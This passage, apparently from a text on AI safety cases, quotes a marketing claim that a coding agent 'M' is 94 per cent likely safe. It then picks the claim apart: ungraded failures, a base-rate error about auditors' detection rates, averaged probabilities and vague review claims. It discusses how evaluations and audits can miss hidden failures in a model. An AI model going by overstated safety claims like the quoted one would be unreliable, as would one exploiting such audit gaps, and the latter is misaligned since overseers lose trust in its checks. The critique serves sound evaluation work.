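> M has passed a comprehensive safety evaluation of 5,200 tasks with no failures, and we are 98 per cent confident that it behaves well. Our auditors, who have a 90 per cent success rate, found no hidden failures, so we are 90 per cent confident that there are none. Overall, we are 94 per cent confident that M is safe. We have mitigated all identified risks, and independent experts have reviewed our safety case.

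"No failures" should be "no failures that our graders noticed". "Comprehensive" suggests that the tests covered every condition M will meet, but no one can test a general coding agent that fully. The text also omits the version, the dates and the permitted uses, so a customer who reads it after the next update cannot tell whether it still applies.

The sentence about the auditors contains two mistakes. It treats their score of nine out of ten as their true detection rate, which may be much lower. It also treats the detection rate as the probability that M is free of hidden failures, but that probability depends on how common hidden failures are in models like M. Suppose an audit catches 90 per cent of models with hidden failures. If half of all models like M had them, a clean result would leave a 9 per cent chance that M does. If 5.2 per cent had them, the chance would be about half a per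 cent.

The company got 94 per cent by averaging 98 and 90, which makes the joint claim more probable than its weaker part. With those figures, the joint claim could be at most 90 per cent probable. The 94 per cent is still lower than the specimen's figure for the joint claim, so the marketing version doesn't make M look better than the specimen does. But a customer can't check the figure or work out what it should be after an update.

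"We have mitigated all identified risks" is close to the claim Kelly warned about, and it leaves out any risk nobody has identified. It also hides the open defeaters, as the word "completed" hid the Nimrod's open hazards. "Independent experts have reviewed our safety case" leaves out how independent the experts were, how long they spent on the review and whether they advised against release.
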